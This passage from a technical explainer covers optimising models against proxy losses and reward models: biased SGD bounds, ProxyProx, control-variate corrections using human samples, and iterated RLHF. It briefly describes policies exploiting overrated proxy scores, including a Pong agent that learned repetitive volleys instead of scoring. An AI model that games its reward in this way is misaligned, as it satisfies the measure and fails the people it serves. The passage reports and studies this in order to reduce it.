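The slower evaluation in the crystal search was itself a learned model, chosen because it was more accurate than the faster one. Feng and colleagues give no convergence proof and did not test reinforcement learning agents. Between repairs to the proxy, such an agent could shift its proposals towards candidates that the proxy scores too highly.

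## Gradient descent on a proxy loss with a correction from the true loss

A trust-region method works because its model has the right slope at the current design, but measuring that slope can take one simulation per parameter. In much of machine learning, estimating the slope takes far less computation. When the true loss compares a network's output with a correct label, a single labelled example gives a rough estimate of the gradient with respect to every weight at once. A developer can then do most of the optimisation on a proxy loss and use occasional gradients of the true loss to correct it.

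### What happens without a correction

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small random batch of data. The estimates are noisy, but the noise averages out over many steps. Gradients from a proxy also contain a bias, which doesn't average out. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, worked out how much harm this does. They assume that at every point

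‖bias‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖² + ζ²,

where ∇f is the gradient of the true loss f. The first part of the bias shrinks along with the true gradient, and the second part, ζ², may stay constant. If m is below 1 and the step size γ is small enough, then after T steps

average of ‖∇f‖² ≤ (2F/(γT) + γHσ² + ζ²) / (1 − m).

F is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss, H is the largest curvature of f, and σ² bounds the noise variance. Training for longer shrinks the first term towards zero, and smaller steps reduce the second. Neither affects the third, so training may settle where the squared gradient is still ζ²/(1 − m). Ajalloeian and Stich give an example that reaches this value exactly, so no better general bound is possible.

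The toy case, with true loss (w − 1)² and proxy (w − 0.8)², also reaches this limit. The proxy's gradient is too high by 0.4 everywhere, so ζ² = 0.16 and m = 0, and the squared gradient of the true loss where training stops is also 0.16. For losses whose squared gradient is always at least 2μ times the excess loss, a second theorem limits the final excess loss to ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)), apart from noise. In the toy case μ = 2, so this limit is 0.04, which equals the true loss where the run settled.

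A bias that shrinks with the true gradient is much less harmful. If ζ = 0, training still reaches a stationary point for any m below 1, although it takes more steps. Developers rely on this when they transmit only the largest entries of a gradient to save bandwidth. Ajalloeian and Stich trained an image classifier with 1% of the entries and reached the same training error as with the full gradient, but more slowly. A learned proxy would have this kind of bias only if its gradient vanished wherever the true gradient did.

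In other cases a constant bias causes training to diverge. Suppose the true loss has a slope of 1 for all x above 1, and the biased gradient is always 2 too low. Gradient descent starting at x = 2 therefore uses a slope of −1, so every step moves x further from the optimum.

*A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* finds the same kind of limit in a more general framework, so the way to overcome it is to shrink the bias itself.

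*Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) tested how fast the bias has to shrink on a problem with ten variables. With a bias of n^(−1/4) at step n, training converged at the same rate as with no bias. At that rate, a bias that starts at 1 falls to 0.1 by step 10,000.

### Correcting the proxy's slope

Woodworth, Mishchenko and Bach (2023), in *Two Losses Are Better Than One*, remove the bias with a method called ProxyProx. Each round has four steps:

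1. Estimate the gradient g of the true loss at the current weights w_k, using a small batch of costly data.
2. Calculate the gradient of the proxy p at the same point.
3. Add a linear term to the proxy so that its gradient at w_k becomes g.
4. Minimise the corrected proxy, with a penalty on the distance moved.

The new weights w_(k+1) are therefore approximately the w that minimises

p(w) + (g − ∇p(w_k)) · (w − w_k) + ‖w − w_k‖² / (2η),

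where a larger η allows longer steps. If the proxy is zero everywhere, this reduces to ordinary SGD with step size η. The fourth step can take a lot of computation, but it uses only the proxy. The developer doesn't need to find the exact minimum either, and can check during training whether an approximate one is good enough.

ProxyProx and the trust-region algorithm both match the proxy's slope to the true objective's, but only the trust-region algorithm tests each step against the true objective. ProxyProx relies on the distance penalty to keep steps short enough, so a single step can make the true loss worse.

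The proxy's minimum can be in the wrong place, because only changes in the proxy's slope affect the result. At the minimum of the expression above,

∇p(w_(k+1)) − ∇p(w_k) + g + (w_(k+1) − w_k)/η = 0.

If the weights have stopped moving, the two proxy gradients cancel and the last term is zero. That leaves g = 0, so without noise the method can stop only at a stationary point of the true loss.

### How similar the curvature has to be

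Woodworth and colleagues require the proxy's curvature to resemble that of the true loss. Two losses are δ-similar if their matrices of second derivatives (Hessians) never differ by more than δ in any direction:

‖∇²f(w) − ∇²p(w)‖ ≤ δ for every w.

In the toy case, the true loss has a second derivative of 2. A proxy of the form a(w − 0.8)² has a second derivative of 2a, so δ = |2 − 2a|. The theorems for ProxyProx hold for any η up to 1/(4δ). The following runs all use a proxy of this form and start at w = 0.

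| Proxy | δ | Distance penalty | w after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w − 0.8)² | 0 | None | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1.5(w − 0.8)² | 1 | None | 0.667, 0.889, 0.963 | 0.333 |
| 1.5(w − 0.8)² | 1 | η = 1/(4δ) | 0.286, 0.490, 0.636 | 0.714 |
| 0.4(w − 0.8)² | 1.2 | None | 2.5, −1.25, 4.375 | −1.5 |
| 0.4(w − 0.8)² | 1.2 | η = 1/(4δ) | 0.357, 0.587, 0.734 | 0.643 |

As in the trust-region example, one corrected step is enough when the proxy's curvature matches that of the true loss. A proxy that curves too steeply makes the steps too short, but the error still shrinks. A proxy that is too flat puts the minimum too far away, so the steps overshoot. With a = 0.4, the first step goes from 0 to 2.5, and each later step overshoots by more. Without a penalty, the method converges here only if the proxy has more than half the curvature of the true loss. The penalty prevents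 the divergence, but it also slows down the run with a = 1.5, which converges without it.

### What a similar proxy saves

Plain gradient descent could also solve the toy case in one step, with a step size of 0.5. A proxy becomes useful when the true loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, because the direction with the sharpest curvature limits the step size for all of them.

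Suppose the true loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With a step size of 1/100, gradient descent reduces the error in the flatter direction by 1% per step, so removing 99% of it takes about 460 steps. If a proxy has curvatures of 100.5 and 1.5 in the same directions, then δ = 0.5. With η = 1/(4δ), ProxyProx removes 99% of that error in 14 steps, each of which uses one gradient of the true loss.

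The general rates apply to convex losses, which have no local minima other than the global one. To bring the expected loss within ε of the global minimum, a developer needs roughly this many costly gradients, leaving out constants:

| True loss | Plain SGD | ProxyProx |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | HB²/ε + σ²B²/ε² | δB²/ε + σ²B²/ε² |
| Convex, with curvature at least μ | (H/μ) log(HB²/ε) + σ²/(με) | (δ/μ) log(δB²/ε) + σ²/(με) |

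B is the distance from the starting weights to the optimum. Using the proxy replaces H, the largest curvature of the true loss, with δ. It does not change the second term in each formula, which comes from noise in the gradients of the true loss. In the worst case, no method that uses only these noisy gradients can improve on that term.

The saving can therefore be very large or quite small. With H = 100, δ = 1, B = 1, ε = 0.01 and no noise (σ² = 0), the convex formulas give 10,000 gradients without a proxy and 100 with one. With σ² = 10, they give 110,000 and 100,100, a saving of only 9%.

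### Proxies with random labels

For some models, a developer can build a proxy with δ = 0 without any correct labels. One example is a linear model with one feature x, a label y and the loss ½(wx − y)². The slope of the loss in w is (wx − y)x and its curvature is x². The label affects only the slope, so a proxy with the wrong labels still has the right curvature. The same is true of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no labels.

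Woodworth and colleagues suggest medical scans as an application. Unlabelled scans are often plentiful, but each label takes an expert's time. A developer could make the proxy by giving all the scans arbitrary labels, and use as few as one correctly labelled scan per step for the correction. Minimising this proxy without the correction would teach the model nothing about tumours.

One experiment tested ProxyProx on a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with 112 features each, using random labels for the proxy. For the same number of true gradients, ProxyProx was competitive with SGD on the true loss. This confirms that a proxy with meaningless labels does not misdirect training, but is weaker evidence that it saves many labels.

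A second experiment trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The true loss used all 50,000 training images and the proxy used only 2,560. Training on the proxy alone levelled off at about 65% test accuracy. ProxyProx scored well above this and did better than SGD. It could also do better than AdamW, a widely used optimiser, for about the first 25 passes through the full dataset. The comparison counts only use of the full dataset, not the extra computation on the proxy.

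### Losses that are not convex

Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which the guarantee is weaker. Woodworth and colleagues prove that after K steps the average squared gradient is at most

48F/(ηK) + 8σ².

The second term doesn't shrink with more steps or a smaller η, so with noisy gradients, training may reach only a neighbourhood of a stationary point, as it does under a constant bias in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023). It is unclear whether the method can behave this badly or whether a better proof would remove the term.

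Chayti and Karimireddy (2022), in *Optimization with Access to Auxiliary Information*, had already proposed a related method without this limit. It measures a gradient of the true loss at a point x, then takes K steps with corrected proxy gradients before measuring again. At a later point y, the corrected gradient is

∇p(y) − ∇p(x) + ∇f(x).

Its error is at most δ‖y − x‖, so it is exact at x and gets less reliable as training moves away from x. The error goes to zero as training converges and the steps get shorter.

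They also prove that mixing in some true gradients is not enough. In the toy case, suppose a developer takes one gradient step on the true loss, then nine on the proxy (w − 0.8)², and repeats this with a step size of 0.1. The run ends up cycling between about w = 0.806 and w = 0.845, because the nine proxy steps undo most of the progress from the true one. If the developer also uses each true gradient to correct the nine steps that follow, the run needs no extra true gradients and goes from w = 0 to 0.893 after one cycle, 0.988 after two and 0.999 after three.

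When the true gradients are noisy, a correction based on a single batch would carry that batch's noise into all K steps. Chayti and Karimireddy's main algorithm, AuxMOM, therefore keeps a running average of the measured differences between the true and proxy gradients. In most of their experiments, each new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest difference. When δ is small, the difference changes slowly, so older measurements remain useful.

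For small ε, the number of true gradients SGD needs to reach a squared gradient norm of ε is dominated by a term proportional to HFσ²/ε². AuxMOM replaces this term with one proportional to δFσ_d²/ε², where σ_d² is the variance of the measured differences. With H = 100, δ = 10 and equal variances, the term is ten times smaller. Correlated noise in the two gradients can also reduce σ_d². If each gradient has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the difference has a variance of 0.2. Chayti and Karimireddy leave open how to obtain such correlated gradients.

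The guarantee is only for a stationary point, and it requires many proxy steps for each true gradient, at least in proportion to H/δ.

### Experiments with poor proxies

Chayti and Karimireddy tested AuxMOM on handwritten digits, with a proxy loss that used rotated images. Rotation can make one digit look like another, as when an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. As the angle increased from 0° to 180°, uncorrected mixing became less accurate on upright digits, while AuxMOM lost little accuracy. The results were similar when the proxy's images had wrong labels.

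In another test, the proxy used a random fifth of the training images. Training only on that fifth lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on the digits and nearly 10 on two sets of photographs. AuxMOM roughly matched the accuracy of training on all the images. With smaller subsets, it took longer but reached a similar accuracy. The networks were small and simple, so these results may not hold for larger ones.

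The experiments also compared AuxMOM with fine-tuning, which trains on the proxy first and then only on the true loss. The last phase of fine-tuning doesn't use the proxy, so the proxy's bias doesn't affect the final result. Fine-tuning was slower than AuxMOM when the proxy and the true loss had similar curvatures, but faster in a one-variable problem with δ = 10, ten times the curvature of the true loss. A correction helps little when the proxy's curvature is that far off, since even a proxy that is zero everywhere has a δ no larger than H.

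These experiments don't verify the theory for neural networks. Chayti and Karimireddy say that δ-similarity does not hold in general for their intended applications, because even the true loss may not have bounded curvature. Developers also need to know δ to choose the step size, and Woodworth and colleagues warn that δ may be hard to estimate. Researchers still rely on δ-similarity. *TIGER* (2026), which describes a faster method of the same type, calls it standard, and *SILAGE* (2026) estimates similar constants from differences in second derivatives.

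### What a human judge does not supply

All these methods need the gradient of the true loss with respect to the model's weights. Developers can compute it from a correct label because they know the formula that turns an output and a label into a loss. But a person who rates an answer 7 out of 10 gives only a number, and can't say how it would change if one of the model's billions of weights were slightly larger.

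The developer could change all the weights slightly in a random direction, have the judge score the model before and after, and estimate the slope from the difference. Ajalloeian and Stich's analysis covers this method. The number of steps it needs grows in proportion to the number of weights, which rules it out for a large language model. Smaller changes reduce the bias of the estimate, but they also make it more sensitive to any inconsistency in the scores.

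Reinforcement learning gets around this with a policy gradient. The policy's average score is the sum of π(y | x) × score(y) over all outputs y, and its gradient equals

the average of score(y) × ∇log π(y | x) over outputs y drawn from π.

The judge provides the score, and the developer can calculate the other factor from the model. Suppose a policy with a single adjustable number θ gives answer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and answer B otherwise. At θ = 0, each answer has a probability of 50%. If A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.4, the true gradient is 0.1. A single judged answer gives an estimate of 0.4 if it is A and −0.2 if it is B. The estimates average to 0.1, but half of them have the wrong sign. Subtracting a typical score from each judgement reduces this noise but can't remove all of it when there are many possible answers. ProxyProx does not reduce the noise either, so a proxy helps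 least where its help would be most valuable.

The random-label trick also fails for policies. In the two-answer example, the curvature of the average score is proportional to the difference between the two scores, so the ratio δ/H is the proxy's error in that difference divided by the true difference. A proxy that scores the answers 0.7 and 0.5 has a ratio of 0.5, so it could help somewhat. A proxy that swaps the two scores has a ratio of 2, so it is worse than no proxy. A proxy that overrates both answers equally has a ratio of zero. For a policy, similar curvature therefore requires the reward model to be roughly right about which answers are better and by how much.

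*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, 2025) applies a correction directly to policy gradients. It combines a small amount of data from the real environment with a large amount from a simulator, where data is easier to collect. The simulator data reduces noise in the gradient estimate without adding bias. Under standard assumptions, training converges to a locally optimal policy in the real environment, and does so faster than with the real data alone.

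The noise falls most when the real and simulated results are strongly correlated. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026) correlates them by starting the simulator in the same state as the real run and using the same random numbers to choose actions. Matched results are easier to get with language models, because the reward model can score the same answers that people have judged. Developers can therefore correct the scores directly instead of correcting the gradients of a loss.

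## Correcting a cheap judge with a random sample of human labels

Suppose a reward model gives 10,000 answers an average score of 0.80. Human judges grade a random 500 of them, and their grades average 0.15 lower than the reward model's scores for the same answers. A good estimate of the average human grade for all 10,000 is then 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. This estimate uses all of the reward model's scores, and the human sample removes any systematic error in them. Developers can apply the same correction to individual scores during training. Training then follows the true reward on average, however bad the reward model is, but the correction adds noise.

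### The corrected score

Let p(y) be the proxy's score for an output y and h(y) the human grade. The proxy scores every output, and a judge grades each one with probability q. The corrected score is

p(y) if nobody grades the output, and

p(y) + (h(y) − p(y))/q if a judge does.

Its average over the random choice of what to grade is

(1 − q) × p(y) + q × [p(y) + (h(y) − p(y))/q] = h(y).

The proxy's score cancels out on average. If the proxy scores an answer 0.9, the judge would score it 0.4, and q is 10%, then the corrected score is 0.9 with probability 90% and −4.1 with probability 10%. Its average is 0.4, the judge's score.

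The proof requires every answer to have a known, non-zero chance of being graded by a human, and that chance must not depend on the verdict the grader would give. The developer can have doubtful answers graded more often, provided that each correction uses that answer's own probability of being graded. But if graders see only the answers that users complain about, the correction can be wrong by any amount. The corrected score also includes any errors that the graders share.

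### An unbiased policy gradient

A policy gradient multiplies each score by a factor that doesn't depend on who grades the output. Replacing the human grade with the corrected score therefore leaves the average unchanged and gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true reward.

In the earlier two-answer example, the policy gives A and B equal probability, their true scores are 0.8 and 0.4, and the true gradient is 0.1. A proxy that swaps the two scores has a gradient of −0.1, so training on it alone moves the policy towards the worse answer. With the correction and q = 10%, a sampled A contributes 0.2 if no human grades it and 2.2 if one does, for an average of 0.4. A sampled B contributes −0.4 or 1.6, for an average of −0.2. Together they average 0.1, the true gradient.

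Standard results for stochastic gradient descent therefore apply to the true reward. If that reward is smooth and the noise has bounded variance, the average squared gradient after T steps can fall in proportion to 1/√T, and training approaches a stationary point. The bias term in Ajalloeian and Stich's analysis is zero here, so it doesn't keep training a fixed distance from such a point.

For this to work, the human judges must grade outputs of the current policy. In the three-answer example, the reference policy gives the bad answer 0.01% of the time. With q = 1%, a human judge would see it about once in a million outputs. Until then, every sample of it would get the proxy's mistaken score of 1, so training might make the answer more common for a while. But once the policy gives it 10% of the time, a human judge sees it about once in 1,000 outputs and each time the corrected score is −99.

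A simpler correction of this kind is the baseline, a typical score that developers subtract to reduce noise. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains that the gradient stays unbiased only if the subtracted term averages zero, and that breaking this condition can make the policy converge to a worse result. A baseline that depends only on the prompt meets this condition, but a proxy score depends on the answer, so developers who subtract it must also add back its average contribution using the ungraded outputs.

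*ABC* (2026) uses learned predictions of reward to reduce noise in the gradient without biasing it. It is designed for tasks such as mathematics, where a program computes the true reward, so it addresses noisy gradients rather than a shortage of human grades.

### How much noise the proxy removes

Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate. Its average is known or easy to estimate, and it tends to rise and fall with the quantity of interest. They also give it a weight λ, so the uncorrected score becomes λp and the correction becomes (h − λp)/q. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

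If proxy scores are plentiful, the average of λp is known almost exactly, and the remaining noise comes from the graded sample. With n grades, the variance of the estimated average is

(Var(h) − 2λ Cov(h, p) + λ² Var(p)) / n.

This is smallest when λ = Cov(h, p)/Var(p), where it equals

(1 − ρ²) × Var(h)/n,

and ρ is the correlation between proxy scores and human grades. Without the proxy, the variance would be Var(h)/n. The developer can therefore reach the same precision with a fraction 1 − ρ² of the grades. At ρ = 0.7 this is 51%, or about half, and at ρ = 0.9 it is 19%, or about a fifth.

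The weight matters most when the proxy is poor or its scores are too spread out. The table below gives the number of grades needed relative to using no proxy.

| Correlation ρ | Spread of proxy scores relative to grades | No weight (λ = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Equal | 140% | 91% |
| 0.5 | Equal | 100% | 75% |
| 0.7 | Equal | 60% | 51% |
| 0.9 | Equal | 20% | 19% |
| 0.9 | Double | 140% | 19% |

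With equal spreads, an unweighted correction is worse than no proxy whenever ρ is below 0.5. In the last row, the proxy's scores correlate strongly with the grades but vary twice as much, so subtracting them adds more noise than it removes. A weight of 0.45 fixes this. Developers usually have to estimate the weight from the same grades, which adds a small bias that shrinks quickly as the sample grows.

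The share of outputs that judges grade also affects the noise. For a single output, the variance of the corrected score is

Var(h) + ((1 − q)/q) × the average of (h − λp)².

The second term grows roughly as 1/q. If ρ = 0.9, the grades have a variance of 1, and the developer has shifted the weighted proxy so that it is right on average, the average squared difference is 0.19.

| Share graded (q) | Variance of one corrected score | Outputs needed | Grades needed |
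|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1× | 100% |
| 10% | 2.7 | 2.7× | 27% |
| 1% | 19.8 | 19.8× | 20% |
| 0.1% | 191 | 191× | 19% |

The last two columns compare each human-graded share with grading every output, at the same precision. Lowering the share from 10% to 1% saves some grades but requires seven times as many outputs, and lowering it to 0.1% saves almost no more grades. Small shares also make individual training steps erratic. With q = 1% and 256 outputs per step, about 8% of steps would include no human grades and would follow the uncorrected proxy.

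All these figures treat ρ as fixed, although it can fall as training changes what the policy writes.

### Savings in language evaluation

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) tested how much a control variate reduces the number of human judgements needed to evaluate text. They collected 10,000 judgements of machine-written summaries and answers to questions. Their proxies were automatic metrics, most of which measure word overlap with a reference text. The control variate reduced the number of judgements needed by only 7% to 13%.

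One reason is that the metrics correlated poorly with human judgement on individual outputs. For one question-answering system, the correlation was 0.31. The metric gave low scores to many correct answers that were worded differently from the reference.

The other reason is that people disagree. If ρ now stands for the correlation with the average verdict of many judges, the share of judgements needed is

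(1 − ρ² + γ) / (1 + γ),

where γ is the variance between judges of the same output, divided by the variance in average quality between outputs. On most of the questions they asked, γ was close to 1. Even a perfect proxy would then save only half of the judgements, because the remaining noise comes from the judges. Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no unbiased method using the same judgements and metric has a lower worst-case variance, so a cleverer formula would not help without further assumptions.

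Changing what workers are asked to do can lower γ, though it also changes what the evaluation measures. When workers edited a summary until it was acceptable, and the amount of editing was the score, γ was about a third of its value for ratings on a scale.

Language models make better proxies than word overlap, but the savings are still modest. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimated how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, using judges ranging from a 2-billion-parameter reward model to GPT-4. An off-the-shelf judge reduced the number of human judgements needed by up to 12.2%, and one fine-tuned on earlier human judgements reduced it by up to 24.8%. Since the saving is ρ², these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and 0.50, well below the 0.7 needed to halve the number of labels. A developer can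 estimate ρ from a small pilot sample to find out in advance whether the correction is worthwhile.

These results matter for training because a developer can get an unbiased gradient from the graded outputs alone, so the proxy helps only by reducing the number of grades needed. At a correlation of 0.35, a run that would need 100,000 human grades without a proxy would still need about 88,000 with one.

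### Corrections in language-model training

In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues developed the idea into a general statistical framework, prediction-powered inference. It combines a small labelled sample with many machine predictions to estimate quantities such as averages and regression coefficients, and its error bars are valid even if the predictions are biased. The first version used no weight, and a follow-up chose the weight that minimises the variance.

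*PPI-SVRG* (2026) extends the framework to training by combining it with an established method for reducing noise in gradient descent. It finds that better predictions lower the final error but don't change the rate of convergence.

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) correct the DPO loss for bias in an AI judge's labels. They calculate the loss on a large set of comparisons labelled by the judge. On a smaller set with both human and AI labels, they measure how much the loss changes when the AI labels replace the human ones, and subtract that change from the loss on the large set. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones, they reweight the human-labelled set to match.

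The policy's shortfall provably has one part that shrinks as the number of AI labels grows and another proportional to √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is the rate at which the AI and human judges disagree. Errors in the reweighting add a third part. Cutting the disagreement from 40% to 10% reduces the second part as much as collecting four times as many human labels. The proof assumes that the policy can represent the true reward and that the human-labelled answers cover the AI-labelled ones well.

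One test used a model with 125 million parameters, trained to write positive film reviews. To imitate a poor AI judge, 40% of the labels were flipped at random, and the correct labels were then restored for a fifth of the data. Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels beat the starting model 83.9% of the time. The corrected version beat it 93.3% of the time, and DPO with every label correct beat it 96.1% of the time. GPT-4o-mini stood in for the human judges.

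This shows that correcting bad labels is much better than mixing them in. It doesn't show that the bad labels were useful, because Xia and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO trained on only the correct fifth of the labels. Labels that are wrong 40% of the time have a correlation of only 0.2 with the truth if both outcomes are equally common. By the variance formula, an unweighted correction would then have 60% more variance than using the correct labels alone.

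In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on reward models, DPO and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and rescales their scores by the group's average and standard deviation. This rescaling is nonlinear, so applying it to corrected scores would bring bias back. Instead, they rescaled the true and proxy scores separately, calculated a gradient from each, and combined the gradients.

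Corrections to a reward model or to DPO use a fixed set of comparisons, so they remove the proxy's average error only on those comparisons. The policy can still move to outputs the comparisons don't cover. The GRPO version is closer to the scheme described at the start of this section, because it scores the policy's latest outputs at every step.

### Trading bias for less noise

Frankel and colleagues argue that insisting on an unbiased gradient wastes a good proxy. However many proxy labels the developer adds, the variance cannot fall below S/n, where n is the number of human labels in the batch and S is the part of the gradient noise that the proxy cannot predict. Their method puts a weight a on the human correction and accepts a bias of (1 − a)B, where B is the size of the proxy gradient's bias. With unlimited proxy labels, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

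a = B² / (B² + S/n).

If S/n is 0.01 and B is 0.1, the best weight is 0.5. The expected squared error falls from 0.01 to 0.005, but a bias of 0.05 remains. If B is 1, the weight is 0.99 and the method is almost unbiased. The developer doesn't know B or S, so the algorithm adjusts the weights during training.

Each step has lower error, but over a long run training may reach only a neighbourhood of a stationary point. This is because the paper's convergence bound includes the average squared error of the gradient, which does not shrink with more steps. The paper also describes a variant that gradually removes the bias.

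In the experiments, the biased method did better than an unbiased one with a tuned weight. When 1% of the comparisons had correct labels and the proxy was wrong 20% of the time, the reward model's accuracy was 77% with the biased method, 70% with the unbiased one and 64% with the correct labels alone. On school mathematics problems, GRPO with the biased method reached 72.1% when 5% of the prompts had correct rewards. The unbiased method was 1.5 to 2 points behind at every share of correct rewards tested.

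Most of these proxies were correct labels with some flipped at random, which is easier to correct than a consistent bias such as a preference for long answers. Frankel and colleagues also tried real reward models as proxies. Their method raised accuracy from 66% to 71% even with a randomly initialised proxy that matched human preferences 50% of the time, no better than chance. This result is hard to explain, because such a proxy should carry no information about human preferences. Some of the gain may come from another effect, such as less overfitting to the few correct labels.

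### The hybrid gradient

In *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback*, Benslimane, Ye and colleagues (2026) also mix an unbiased gradient with a biased one, but they remove the bias by improving the proxy. They study repeated decisions such as choosing a delivery route. The policy samples a guess at the travel time on every road, takes the fastest route under that guess, and observes only the total time for that route.

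Their update combines two estimates:

g = α × g_real + (1 − α) × g_model.

The first is an ordinary policy gradient that uses the observed cost. It is unbiased but noisy. The second uses the cost predicted by a separate model, which the algorithm retrains after every decision. The second is less noisy once the model is accurate, but any error in the model biases it.

The mixture keeps a fraction 1 − α of that bias, so training would converge to the wrong point if the cost model were frozen. In the toy case, an equal mix of the true gradient and the gradient of the proxy (w − 0.8)² converges to w = 0.9, halfway between the two optima. The random-sample correction would have no such bias, because it subtracts the proxy's error instead of only reducing it.

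Benslimane and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the true expected cost nevertheless falls in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, the standard rate for an unbiased method. The proof relies on three properties:

- The correct cost model is the same whatever the policy does, so the model is learning a fixed target.
- The model can represent the true average costs exactly.
- The policy's decisions stay varied enough to reveal all the costs that the model has to learn.

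More data then reduces the model's error, and with it the bias. The guarantee is of convergence to a stationary point. Benslimane and colleagues also propose replacing the predicted cost with a function that is easier to optimise. That version converges to a stationary point of a mixture of the true cost and the replacement, which may not be a stationary point of the true cost.

They compared the hybrid with each of its parts on four tasks, using total regret averaged over 30 runs.

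| Task | Real feedback gradient only | Model gradient only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting items | 400,000 | 199,000 | 168,000 |
| Shortest path | 1.81 million | 1.58 million | 1.50 million |
| Pricing | 85,500 | 70,200 | 70,000 |
| Energy scheduling | 160 million | 35.0 million | 38.5 million |

Using the unbiased gradient alone gave the highest regret on every task, so its noise did more harm than the model's bias. Adding it to the model gradient helped on the first two tasks and made little difference on the others. These runs changed α over time and rescaled the gradients, which the theorems do not cover.

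The hybrid also uses a real outcome in every round, whereas a developer paying for human judgements would have them for only a small share of outputs. The second and third properties are also harder to achieve with a language model. A reward model may not be able to represent human judgement exactly, and a policy that has settled on one style of answer produces little evidence about other styles.

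## Retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs

The random-sample correction adjusts individual scores but leaves the reward model as it was. Developers can also use new judgements to retrain the reward model, so that it becomes more accurate on what the policy now writes. Researchers call this iterated RLHF when it runs as a loop:

1. Sample pairs of outputs from the current policy.
2. Ask the judges which output in each pair is better.
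3. Refit the reward model to the new comparisons, usually together with the old ones.
4. Train the policy against the new reward model, then return to step 1.

Retraining can help even when the reward model is too simple to match the true reward everywhere. Suppose the true reward of an answer x hundred words long is 4x − x², which is highest at 200 words, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. A line fitted to answers of around 100 words slopes upwards, so a policy trained on it writes ever longer answers. More comparisons of 100-word answers would not help, because the line already fits those as well as a line can. But once the answers reach 300 words, a line fitted to the new answers slopes downwards. If the policy moves only a little in each round of retraining, its answers settle near 200 words.

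### Early uses of the loop

Christiano and colleagues retrained their reward model throughout their 2017 experiments. They collected the first comparisons from an untrained policy, then reduced the rate of labelling in inverse proportion to the time already spent on training. At that rate, the steps from one million to two million would produce about as many comparisons as the steps from ten million to twenty million. The reward model had plenty of data early on, and people still saw some of the policy's latest behaviour late in the run.

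The team also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, with poor results. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the early clips did not show, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The team concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

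Bai and colleagues (2022) used the loop for a language model in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their reward models were unreliable for high-scoring answers because the training data contained few such answers, so the researchers updated the reward model and the policy about once a week with new human comparisons. To check that the benefit did not come only from having more data, they trained two assistants on datasets of equal size. One contained only comparisons from early models, and the other mixed these with comparisons from later models. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

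### Four rounds with a simulated judge

These results show that new comparisons help, but they don't show whether the loop eventually stops overoptimisation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 million or 160 million, and a gold reward model of 7 billion.

In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The team then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They measured the gold score on 2,000 other instructions, and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. They varied three parts of the loop:

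| Part of the loop | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | All rounds so far | Highest gold scores |
| | A sample from all rounds, the size of one round | Well above a single round, but below using everything |
| | Latest round only | Slightly below the sample |
| Reward used to train the policy | Latest reward model | About as good as the combinations, with small models |
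| | Average or lowest score of all reward models so far | Much better with the larger reward models |
| | One model with the averaged weights of all so far | No clear gain over the latest model |
| Policy at the start of each round | Original policy | Most reliable |
| | A point between the last round's start and end | Steady improvement, but lower scores |
| | Latest policy | Average gold score never above zero in rounds three and four |

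When each round started from the original policy, several rounds of retraining did substantially better than one, however the comparisons were chosen. The difference was largest when the policy had moved far from the original. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, the gold score of the first-round policy fell below zero, while the fourth-round policies kept positive scores.

Training on only the latest round is the most informative test of the loop, because the reward model had 1,000 comparisons in both the first and fourth rounds. The improvement must therefore come from which outputs the gold model compared, not how many.

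Using all the comparisons brought a further gain, mainly between 50 and 200 nats, but it may have little to do with the loop. By the fourth round the reward model had 4,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues had found that four times as much data raises the gold score substantially even with a frozen reward model. Wolf and colleagues also attribute the gain to more data. The study does not include a single round with 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, which would have shown how much of the total improvement required retraining.

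Combining reward models made little difference with 70 million parameters. With 160 million, taking the average or the lowest of their scores worked nearly as well by the fourth round as training on all the comparisons. Combining models avoids training on an ever-larger dataset, but the developer has to run every reward model during policy training.

For most methods, the improvements became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setup the team tried. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again once optimisation had gone far enough, although this happened fastest in the first round. Retraining therefore extended the range over which the reward model was reliable, but the policy could still leave it. The models were small and the judge was perfectly consistent, so the number of useful rounds could be different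 with large models and human judges.

### Why early overoptimisation is hard to undo

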